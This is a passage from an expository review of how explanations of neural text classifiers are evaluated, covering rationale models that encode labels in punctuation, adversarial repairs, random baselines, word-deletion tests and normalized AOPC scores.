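Input reduction leaves nonsense behind, which Feng and colleagues attributed to their models never having trained on fragments. That explanation does not work for *selective rationalisation*, a design in which the classifier receives only fragments, both in training and in use. In Lei and colleagues' 2016 model, for example, a generator selects a fragment of the text, called the rationale, and the predictor receives only that. The design is attractive because the rationale is a step in making the prediction, so nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. Yet such pairs of networks can learn to predict the right label from a rationale that is just a full stop.

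### Training the two networks together

For a text $X$ of $l$ tokens, the generator outputs a mask $M$, a row of zeros and ones in which 1 means "selected". The rationale is $M \odot X$, the text with all unselected tokens blanked out, and the predictor $f_p$ computes label probabilities from it. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks, $\theta_g$ and $\theta_p$, to minimise

$$H_c\bigl(Y, f_p(M \odot X)\bigr) + \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} M_t - s\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}|M_t - M_{t-1}|$$

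The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $Y$. The second is the sparsity constraint, which penalizes selecting more or less than a chosen share $s$ of the text, usually between 10% and 30%. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected tokens, so it favors unbroken phrases. In the sentence "the film was dull and slow", selecting "dull" and "slow" uses a third of the words and makes three switches, while selecting "dull and slow" uses half the words and makes one switch.

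In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say this design provides a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor, but the generator processes the whole text before selecting any words, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the generator selects.

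### Accuracy from a random tenth

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, tested what happens when the generator has no reason to select informative words. They used beer reviews in which people rate appearance, aroma and palate separately, and the task was to predict whether the reviewer liked the aroma. The training set had 15,169 positive and 15,169 negative reviews, averaging 144 tokens. They dropped the first term from the generator's objective and set the target share to 10%. The selection was random in the sense that nothing in the generator's training tied it to the label. They then trained a predictor on the selected fragments of about 14 tokens.

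The predictor was about 95% accurate, close to one trained on the full reviews. To check whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to explain this, Liu and colleagues also gave them to the full-text predictor. It scored about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 95% accuracy is on the training reviews and does not carry over to the validation set, which consists of reviews held back from training. Both figures are for aroma. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment for appearance and palate and concluded that only real sentiment carries over.

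They take the high training accuracy as a sign that selection itself can create a correlation. A pattern $T$, such as a punctuation mark, may be independent of the label in the full dataset, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$. But the predictor learns only from the fragments that a generator $g$ picks, and among those $P(Y \mid T, g)$ can differ from $P(Y)$. Training can then widen the difference, because the generator's updates depend on the labels.

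In the random experiment, however, the generator's updates did not depend on the labels. If it had by chance selected different things from positive and negative reviews, it would have done the same on the validation reviews, and the accuracy would have carried over. Memorisation fits the result better. Fourteen tokens from a review identify it almost uniquely, and a network that goes over the same 30,338 reviews many times can learn which label goes with each set of tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor validation result to overfitting. A control experiment with labels assigned by coin flip would help to test this explanation. If the predictor again reached about 95%, memorisation alone would be enough to explain the figure.

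The 58% is also hard to interpret because the full-text predictor never trained on fragments and may have missed evidence in them. In Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's fact-checking experiments, models trained on random fragments scored 10 to 18 points higher on unseen random fragments than models trained on full claims. A better measure of the sentiment in the beer fragments is how well the predictor trained on them does on new reviews.

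The experiment still matters for rationales because, in normal training, only the predictor's training loss guides the generator towards informative words. If the predictor can reduce that loss using arbitrary words, the guidance is weak.

### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

The kind of correlation that Liu and colleagues describe can arise once the generator trains for accuracy. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all of which contain a full stop. Knowing that a review contains one tells you nothing about its label, so the probability of "positive" is 0.5. Now suppose the generator selects a full stop from 800 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones. Then

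$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"." selected}) = \frac{800}{800+100} = 0.889$$

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"." not selected}) = \frac{200}{200+900} = 0.182$$

A predictor that answers "positive" whenever it receives a full stop, and "negative" otherwise, is right on 1,700 of the 2,000 reviews, or 85%.

A small chance imbalance is enough to start this. If the generator happens to select a full stop from 520 positive reviews and 480 negative ones, the probability of "positive" given a selected full stop is 0.52, and the predictor learns to treat a selected full stop as weak evidence for "positive". The generator can then lower the loss by selecting full stops more often from positive reviews, which strengthens the predictor's association. It can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones because it also reads the words it doesn't select. The code therefore works on new reviews about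 as well as the generator can classify them, whereas the fragments memorised in the random experiment didn't help with new reviews.

Liu and colleagues give an example of this, which they admit is cherry-picked. A reviewer describes a "murky, semi-opaque honey" beer with a low head. A model of the standard design correctly predicts a positive rating for the beer's appearance, with a single period as its entire rationale.

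Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had already named this problem *degeneration*, in which the rationale conveys the label through trivial information such as punctuation or position. In their simplest example, the generator selects the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. This one-word rationale is sufficient for the predictor but explains nothing. They also found that giving the generator more information can make degeneration worse. One version first classified the full text, then selected words using that label as an extra input. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

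Joint training often can't get out of such a state, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues call *interlocking*. In their toy example, each text has one informative sentence and one poor one. The loss is 1 if both networks have settled on the informative sentence and 2 if both have settled on the poor one. If only one network switches away from the poor sentence, the loss rises to 10 or 20, so neither can lower the loss by switching alone. They also prove more generally that, with the best predictor for each set of selection probabilities, the expected loss is a concave function of the generator's probabilities. This is because the loss for any fixed predictor is linear in those probabilities, and the minimum of many linear functions is concave. A concave function can have local minima at its extremes, and one of these extremes is always selecting the poor sentence.

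To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained a predictor for 20 passes on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the generator and predictor together in the standard way to predict the rating for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. The generator selected the first sentence in every test review, although people had marked a reason for the palate rating in that sentence in only 0.2% of the reviews. Accuracy was still 75.6%, probably because people who like how a beer looks often also like how it feels in the mouth. Selecting this sentence is a milder failure than selecting a full stop, since the sentence does contain evidence about the rating, but it would still give a reader the wrong reason.

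### Verdicts encoded in the rationale

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that having one model select words and another classify the text from them doesn't make the system interpretable, even when the selected words look sensible. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts. Their selector then picks the first word of the text if that classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A second classifier learns to reproduce the first one's prediction from the selected words, which only requires counting them. The whole system should be about as accurate as the original classifier and is just as opaque.

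A less obvious version selects the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the first classifier's label. Most readers would find these rationales satisfactory. But the selected words only convey a label the classifier has already chosen, and they need not be the words it used to choose it. If the toy classifier labels a review as negative because of the word "film", the rationale would include "dull" and "slow", and readers would not learn that "film" determined the label. A single network can also learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, so inspecting the architecture does not reveal the trick.

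Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the training objective can favor such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than features, and the objective penalises each additional selected feature, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor uses at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and encodes the label in its choice of feature. If the input leaves the label uncertain, different selections can encode different probabilities. In their demonstration on images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

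There are about $2^{63}$ ways to select 14 tokens from a review of 144, and a code for "positive" and "negative" needs only two of these selections. The sparsity constraint therefore limits how much text reaches the predictor, but hardly limits what the choice of tokens can convey.

A selector can also leave out something important without selecting meaningless words. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the useful evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the image, then omit the troponin from the explanation, even though it is the one measurement that mattered for every patient. The predictor can still infer from the type of image whether the troponin was abnormal.

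These arguments establish what the design allows, and the proof concerns the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Evidence on what trained selectors do is harder to get. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. They then showed ten examples of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about as many as they would by guessing. They could not work out how the selector chose its words, though this doesn't prove that it was using a code.

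### Worse rationales from BERT

The beer experiments with full stops and first sentences mostly used GRUs, small recurrent networks similar to LSTMs. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that pretrained models such as BERT select worse words than GRUs, even though they represent language better. The researchers score a rationale by its F1, here the overlap between the selected words and those that people marked. On the aroma reviews, the standard design scored 41.8 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT.

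They also counted what they call *rationalization failures*. A prediction is a failure if the label is right, the rationale contains at most 20% of the words people marked, and at least 30% of the selected tokens are punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. By this definition, BERT failed on 47.7% of the test reviews. With the 30% threshold raised to 50%, it failed on 12.4%. The GRU version failed significantly less often, although its accuracy was slightly lower (78% versus 82% for BERT).

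The looser threshold may exaggerate the problem. The models selected about 20% of each review, and a random selection of that size would contain 20% of the marked words on average. Function words and punctuation are also very common, making up at least six of the 16 tokens in the first sentence of a review that Yuan and colleagues print. A random selection would therefore often count as a failure when the label was right. The 12.4% is better evidence that BERT selects meaningless tokens, and comparing it with the rate for random selections would show how much better.

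Yuan and colleagues argue that BERT's layers mix so much context into every token that the final vectors look alike, so the generator has trouble telling reasons from filler. To measure how much the vectors within a text differ, they added up the variances of all their dimensions. This sum was much smaller in the last layer than in the others. The generator may instead be able to get the verdict from any token because every token's vector reflects the whole review, which would make a code easier to learn. Their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

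To fix this, they use only BERT's first seven layers, where the vectors still differ, as the generator and the other five as the predictor. The generator discards tokens in two steps, and an extra training term compares the predictor's loss on the rationale with its loss on the full text. This raised the F1 on the aroma reviews from 32.0 to 64.0.

### Attempts to break the code

If the generator selects only a full stop, the real evidence remains in the unselected words. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from those words. Training penalizes the generator unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin. On the swamp-water review, their full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Zheng and colleagues object that a generator can satisfy this test and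 still use a code, by selecting all the relevant words and adding the first one or two words of the text as a signal. The predictor can then ignore everything except the signal.

Another approach is to train the predictor to ignore meaningless words. In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed *shortcuts* already in the data, such as a film review's mention of a "lukewarm response" from other reviewers. They identified possible shortcuts by comparing a model's rationales with those of human annotators, then trained the predictor to give all labels equal probability when given these shortcuts. This requires annotated rationales for part of the training data.

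Liu and colleagues use a similar penalty but find the meaningless words without annotations. They add a third network, the attacker, which selects words $Z_A$ from each text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. Training alternates between two steps. One trains the attacker to fool the predictor. The other trains the generator and predictor as usual, with an extra term for the predictor:

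$$\min_{\theta_p} H_c\bigl([0.5, 0.5],\, f_p(Z_A)\bigr)$$

This term trains the predictor to give both labels a probability of 0.5 on whatever the attacker selects.

Suppose the generator selects a full stop from all 1,000 positive reviews and a comma from all 1,000 negative ones, and the attacker selects a full stop from each negative review. The predictor now has a target of 1 for 1,000 full stops and a target of 0.5 for another 1,000, so its best output is the average, 0.75. If a word like "gorgeous" occurs only in positive reviews, the attacker can't select it from a negative one, and the predictor can output 1. The generator's loss would be 0 with either signal if there were no attacker. The attacker raises the loss to 0.288 for the full stop but leaves it at 0 for "gorgeous", so training favors the real evidence.

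Liu and colleagues derive the same 0.75 and present it as reassuring, because it means the predictor will still recognise genuine evidence that occurs equally often in both classes. But the calculation does not depend on the evidence being genuine, so by their own formula the repair makes the full-stop code less useful without eliminating it.

In practice, the repair improved the rationales on all six sets of reviews. These are the results for the standard design with a GRU and a target share of about 10%:

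| Reviews | Accuracy, standard → repaired | F1 of rationale, standard → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 79.7 → 82.8 | 48.8 → 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 82.9 → 86.3 | 63.7 → 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 84.7 → 86.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 97.5 → 97.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 97.5 → 97.0 | 33.5 → 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96.0 → 96.5 | 31.6 → 36.4 |

The standard model classified 97.5% of the hotel service reviews correctly, but its rationales overlapped poorly with what people had marked, so its accuracy revealed little about its rationales. The repair raised the F1 score for this overlap by 13.6 points and lowered accuracy slightly. On beer reviews, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 points over three target shares. The smallest gain could be noise, because Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for the text experiments. The beer scores also reflect almost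 only positive reviews, since just 62 of the 2,618 annotated reviews are negative.

They also report that the attacker reversed the label very often against the standard model and about half the time against the repaired one. The result for the repaired model is weak evidence, because the extra term directly trains the predictor to be undecided on the attacker's selections. The result for the standard model is ambiguous too. A reviewer may praise a beer's appearance and complain about its taste, and an attacker that selects the complaint has found real sentiment about the wrong aspect of the beer.

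The F1 scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. This suits Liu and colleagues' stated aim of finding the words that explain the label in the dataset, whatever the model. But people would also find the rationales of Zheng and colleagues' less obvious selector convincing, so agreement with annotators can't rule that selector out.

Jethani and colleagues propose a check from outside the pair of networks. Training a new model on the selected words will not expose a code, because the new model can learn the code as well. Their method, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator $q$ on random selections instead, keeping or masking each feature by a coin flip:

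$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\bigr]$$

Here $m(x,r)$ is the input $x$ after masking the features that $r$ leaves out. The coin flips don't depend on the text, so the pattern of the mask carries no information about the label. The evaluator therefore has to learn what the visible words imply about the label. If it receives a full stop as the rationale for a positive review, it should give a probability near 0.5, while the predictor that trained with the generator is confident.

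That holds for an ideal evaluator. For a review of 144 tokens, the coin flips keep 72 on average with a standard deviation of 6, so the evaluator will almost never see a selection of only 14 tokens in training. A real network would have to extrapolate to such short rationales, which are outside its training distribution. The check also detects only codes made of uninformative words. If a selector displays "dull" and "slow" for a negative verdict based on "film", the evaluator will also classify the review as negative, and the rationale will pass.

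## Words chosen by explanations against words chosen at random

EVAL-X uses random selections of words for training, and such selections also provide the simplest test of an ordinary attribution. If an explanation has found the words that a classifier uses, changing those words should affect the prediction more than changing the same number of randomly chosen words. In most experiments it does, often by a wide margin. The size of the margin is harder to interpret, because the standard way to measure it gives the classifier sentences that nobody would write.

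### Changing the top-ranked words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tests how often replacing words with near-synonyms misleads a text classifier. Its program, TextFooler, ranks a text's words by a version of the leave-one-out score and replaces the highest-ranked ones first. To see what the ranking contributed, the researchers also replaced randomly chosen words, keeping the share of changed words the same. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews (MR), news topics (AG) and sentence pairs (SNLI).

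| Dataset | Words changed | Original accuracy | Top-ranked words changed | Random words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The last two columns differ by 55 to 68 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as more than 45%. Random changes did roughly a sixth to a third of the damage that ranked changes did.

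The altered texts still read much like normal sentences, so the classifier's errors don't come mainly from broken input. Human judges gave the original and the altered text the same label in 92% of the film reviews they checked and 85% of the SNLI examples, and rated the altered texts as only slightly less grammatical. But part of the gap between the ranked and random versions may come from the set-up. The ranked version skipped stop words (very common words such as "the") in a step that the random version left out. If the random draws included stop words, some of the changes were made to words that rarely affect the label.

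Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, excluded stop words from both sides of the comparison. They deleted up to eight words from each text, either at random or from the top of LIME's ranking. One of their classifiers was FastText, which averages the vectors of a text's words and word pairs, and the other was a bidirectional LSTM. These are the accuracies after three deletions:

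| Dataset | FastText, random | FastText, LIME | LSTM, random | LSTM, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 81.8% | 81.4% | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 91.5% | 91.2% | 95.3% | 90.3% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 94.5% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 91.6% |

For the LSTM, deleting the words LIME chose lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points more than deleting random ones. For FastText, the choice made almost no difference, and deleting eight random words from the DBpedia texts did slightly more harm than deleting LIME's eight. This is odd, because FastText is close to a linear model, and LIME's linear approximation should suit it well. Text length can't fully explain the result, since both models were tested on the same short sentences from SST-2, where the LSTM showed its largest gap. LIME may have ranked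 the words badly for FastText, or it may have ranked them well but no three words affect the model's predictions much. A random baseline can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce a small gap.

Deleting more words makes the comparison less informative on short texts. On SST-2, the LSTM's gap shrank from 11.8 points with three words deleted to 6.2 with eight. The sentences average 18 words, many of them stop words, so eight words drawn at random from the rest will include most of the words LIME would have chosen.

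### Shuffled sentences

Another way to test whether individual words determine a prediction is to keep all the words but shuffle their order. In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) randomly shuffled the words in each test sentence that a classifier had labelled correctly, and counted how often the label stayed the same. They tested four classifiers, including ULMFiT, an LSTM pretrained on general text. The sentences came from SST-2 and from TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer they need.

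| Classifier | SST-2, original accuracy | SST-2, same label when shuffled | TREC-6, original accuracy | TREC-6, same label when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 79.5% | 93.3% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| LSTM | 80.3% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.0% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 92.5% | 83.0% | 95.0% | 66.5% |

The classifiers also remained confident. In most cases, their median confidence in the label of a shuffled sentence was above 0.85.

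Taware and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers rely too much on keywords, but with two labels, a classifier that guessed at random on shuffled sentences would keep its label half the time. More importantly, many shuffled sentences still show which label is right. "Hawaii state a When did become" is still a question about a date, and "slow was film dull the and" is still a complaint. People would probably also give most shuffled sentences the same label as the originals, but Taware and colleagues didn't test this.

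A further experiment shows that BERT could detect the shuffling. After training on data that included shuffled sentences under their own label, BERT recognised 98.0% of the shuffled sentences on SST-2 and 94.6% on TREC-6, while its accuracy on normal sentences hardly changed. The simple LSTM recognised only 33.1% and 28.4%. BERT had made little use of word order before because its original training rarely required it.

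An attribution does not capture word order, so it loses little when order hardly affects the label. In *Out of Order* (2020), about 84% of correct predictions on SST-2 did not change after shuffling. The paper took the sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, found the word with the highest LIME score in each, and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. About 57% of these words were in the dictionary. When the word was positive, the sentence's label was always positive, and when it was negative, the label was negative 94.4% of the time.

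LIME therefore picks out words that fit the label, at least in easy sentences. A random baseline would make this result more informative, because in a short sentence whose label stays the same across five shuffles, a positive or negative word drawn at random would often match the label too.

### Why deleting words distorts the test

Most tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete words, as Desai and colleagues did, or replace them with a placeholder. The classifier learned from complete sentences, so nothing in its training determined how it should respond to a text such as "the film was and". If its confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence, the unfamiliar form of the text, or both.

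Suppose a classifier loses 0.10 of its confidence whenever a sentence becomes ungrammatical. An explanation that marks only irrelevant words could then have a comprehensiveness of 0.10, because deleting those words breaks the grammar. With a more fragile classifier, the score would be higher. Subtracting the score for randomly chosen words removes this error if every deletion disturbs the classifier equally. But deleting a verb may disturb it more than deleting an adjective, and then an explanation scores higher just by marking verbs.

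Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common objection is not strong enough. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words unambiguously caused the fall in its output. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such texts is asking about a different model.

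Their own objection is that people take an attribution to describe what the model learned from its data, but on texts unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on the random numbers that training started from and on the designer's settings. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain its prediction for a word, one replaces the word with the mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in this training, so every explanation depends on the model's response to the mask token by itself.

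Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.30. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first run and 0.65 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word. The same chance variation affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also use the model's output on altered texts.

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2 with ten random seeds each, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, Hase and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy to how strange the altered text was to the model. The two best methods were replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them so that they couldn't influence the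 other tokens. Cutting tokens out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more. Replacing their vectors with zeros, the usual baseline for integrated gradients, lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more.

A fifth method fills each gap with likely words and averages the predictions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though one would expect it to produce the most natural text. The comparison is unfair, however, because the researchers took a majority vote over ten random deletions per text for the other methods but could run only one deletion per text for this one. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single prediction.

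Their main remedy is *counterfactual training*, which adds a copy of each training text with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with removed words by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested.

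This resembles the random masking behind EVAL-X, except that it trains the model being explained rather than a separate evaluator. An explanation can then be faithful to the model that makes the predictions. But to explain a classifier already in use, someone would have to replace it with a retrained one. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that random fragments are only a substitute for the fragments that explanations produce, which would take far too much computation to generate during training.

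### Searching for the best-scoring words

One can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for any set of words. If they measure the quality of an explanation, one could search for the set with the best score instead of using LIME or SHAP.

Hase and colleagues tried several such searches. The simplest, random search, draws up to 1,000 random sets of the required size and keeps the one that scores best. Their own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly exchanges a selected word for an unselected one, keeping the change if the score improves. They averaged sufficiency over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness over explanations that remove those shares. These are the results for BERT after ordinary training, in percentage points:

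| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

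Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. Across ten comparisons, including those on models with counterfactual training, random search beat LIME nine times on sufficiency, and LIME beat random search seven times on comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients did worse than LIME in every comparison. Only local search consistently beat random search.

The random set that beats LIME is the best of 1,000, selected using the model's own output, so its win doesn't show that a typical random set explains a prediction better than LIME. If only one set in 200 is good enough, the chance of missing all of them in 1,000 draws is $0.995^{1000}$, or 0.7%. On short texts, random search can try nearly every possible set. An SNLI example has about 24 tokens, so an explanation that keeps 5% keeps two, and there are fewer than 300 pairs to try. A FEVER document has about 280 tokens,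 which gives around $10^{23}$ ways to keep 14 of them. This difference in the number of possible sets probably explains why local search barely improves on random search for SNLI but has a clearer lead on most of the longer texts.

Search could also run the model up to 1,000 times for each of the four lengths, while LIME ran it about 1,000 times in total to produce a single ranking for all four. With 250 runs per length, search did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in eight.

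For the 500 shortest sentences of SST-2, the researchers could check every possible set of words. The best possible comprehensiveness was 56.3, and LIME reached 52.4, or 93% of it. LIME's words are nearly optimal on short sentences by this measure, though almost any thorough search finds slightly better ones.

Many of the sufficiency scores in the table are negative, meaning that the model is more confident about the selected words than about the whole text. Feng and colleagues saw this too when "did" replaced a whole question. Counterfactual training does not reliably prevent it. On Evidence Inference, where the task is to judge the outcome of a medical trial from a report, the best sufficiency was −20.8 with ordinary training and −20.3 with counterfactual training. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that training on random fragments did not make the reduced inputs longer. A model can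 handle random fragments well and still be overconfident about fragments found by a search.

A search for the shortest text that preserves a model's answer can leave out words the model used. Hase and colleagues discuss this objection, which De Cao and colleagues raised using the example of a model that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, the search returns a single 8, even though the model counted all five digits, as De Cao and colleagues confirmed for a trained network.

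Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked as specified and that the problem is the goal it was given. To find the words that the model "used", we first have to define "used" precisely. This is fair, but nobody has supplied that definition. Until someone does, a perfect sufficiency score means only that the selected words are enough for the model to give the same answer.

### Do the best scores come from exploiting the model?

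Input reduction gave the impression that searching with a model's output leads to nonsense. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, examined whether this happens when the search aims directly for good comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They rank all the words of a text and average over every possible number of top words. If $x_{-l}$ is the text without its top $l$ words, $x_{+l}$ is the text with only those words, $f$ is the model's output for the predicted label, and $L$ is the length of the text, then

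$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{-l})\bigr], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{+l})\bigr]$$

The search maximises $\kappa - \sigma$, where $\kappa$ is the comprehensiveness and $\sigma$ the sufficiency. Because both scores are sums over $l$, the algorithm can build a ranking one word at a time. It tries each word in first place, then each remaining word in second place, and so on, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at every step.

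They tested this on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Their random baseline is a single random ranking, unlike random search, so comparing the standard methods with it shows how much better than chance they are. The last column, calculated from their figures, places each method's comprehensiveness on a scale from the random ranking (0%) to the search (100%).

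| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label changes without the top word | Position between random and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 0% |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 21% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 59% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 75% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 89% |
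| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 100% |

Every method beat the random ranking on all three measures, and LIME scored almost as well as the search. The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME. A version that kept only the best partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and outscored LIME.

Zhou and Shah tested whether the search scores best only because it finds words that happen to change the model's prediction in one particular altered sentence. They added random noise to the rankings, so that neighbouring words changed places. If a word's high rank depended on one specific combination of words, the scores should drop sharply once that combination changed. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures, but they remained the best even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks.

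In a second test, they compared each word's score with the sentiment people had assigned it. An explanation that exploited quirks of the model should give high scores to words without any sentiment, and therefore agree less with people's ratings. The search's scores agreed with those ratings better than any other method's except LIME's. The search also did about as well as other methods in tests where the right answer is known. They conclude that it overfits to the model slightly, if at all.

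The noise test supports a narrower conclusion because the reordered rankings still produce sentences with missing words, so all the inputs remain out of distribution. A model would still pass the test if it responded to a meaningless word in most incomplete sentences but never in complete ones. The second test assumes that the classifier relies on words that people find positive or negative, which is likely for film reviews but would need checking elsewhere.

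This search finds sensible words where input reduction found "did" partly because the tasks differ, since a single word can express an opinion but not a question. The difference in goals probably matters too. Input reduction only has to preserve the label at each step, whereas Zhou and Shah average the score over every length. In a 19-word sentence, a fragment that happens to score well at one length contributes only a twentieth of the sufficiency score, so a word has to matter in many different fragments to rank highly.

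Their results also show that a random baseline can expose a bad test. One published measure adds the words back from least to most important and checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily. On this measure, the random ranking scored best and LIME scored worst. Good explanations rank words that count against the label lowest, so the test adds those words first and confidence falls before it rises. A random order mixes these words with the others, so confidence rises more steadily.

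### Scores that depend on the model

A score can also be misleading when people use it to compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with four tiny models that each take four features, all present in the input, and output 1. (AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in output as features disappear one after another.) The first two models add up weights, so their correct explanations are known exactly:

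$$f_1 = 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

If we remove the features of $f_1$ one at a time, from most to least important, the total fall in the output after each removal is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature.

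The other two models combine features. In $f_3$, either of two features is enough to contribute 0.7, and either of the other two is enough to contribute 0.3. In $f_4$, each contribution requires both of its features. The table also gives the average score over all possible orders, which is the expected score of a random explanation.

| Model | Worst order | Random order (average) | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
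| $f_1$, many features | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| $f_2$, one dominant feature | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| $f_3$, either feature is enough | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| $f_4$, both features needed | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

A random explanation of $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible explanation of $f_1$ or $f_3$. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect explanation scores 0.125 above chance for $f_1$ and 0.275 above chance for $f_2$. Real models differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

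Their solution is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest possible scores for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

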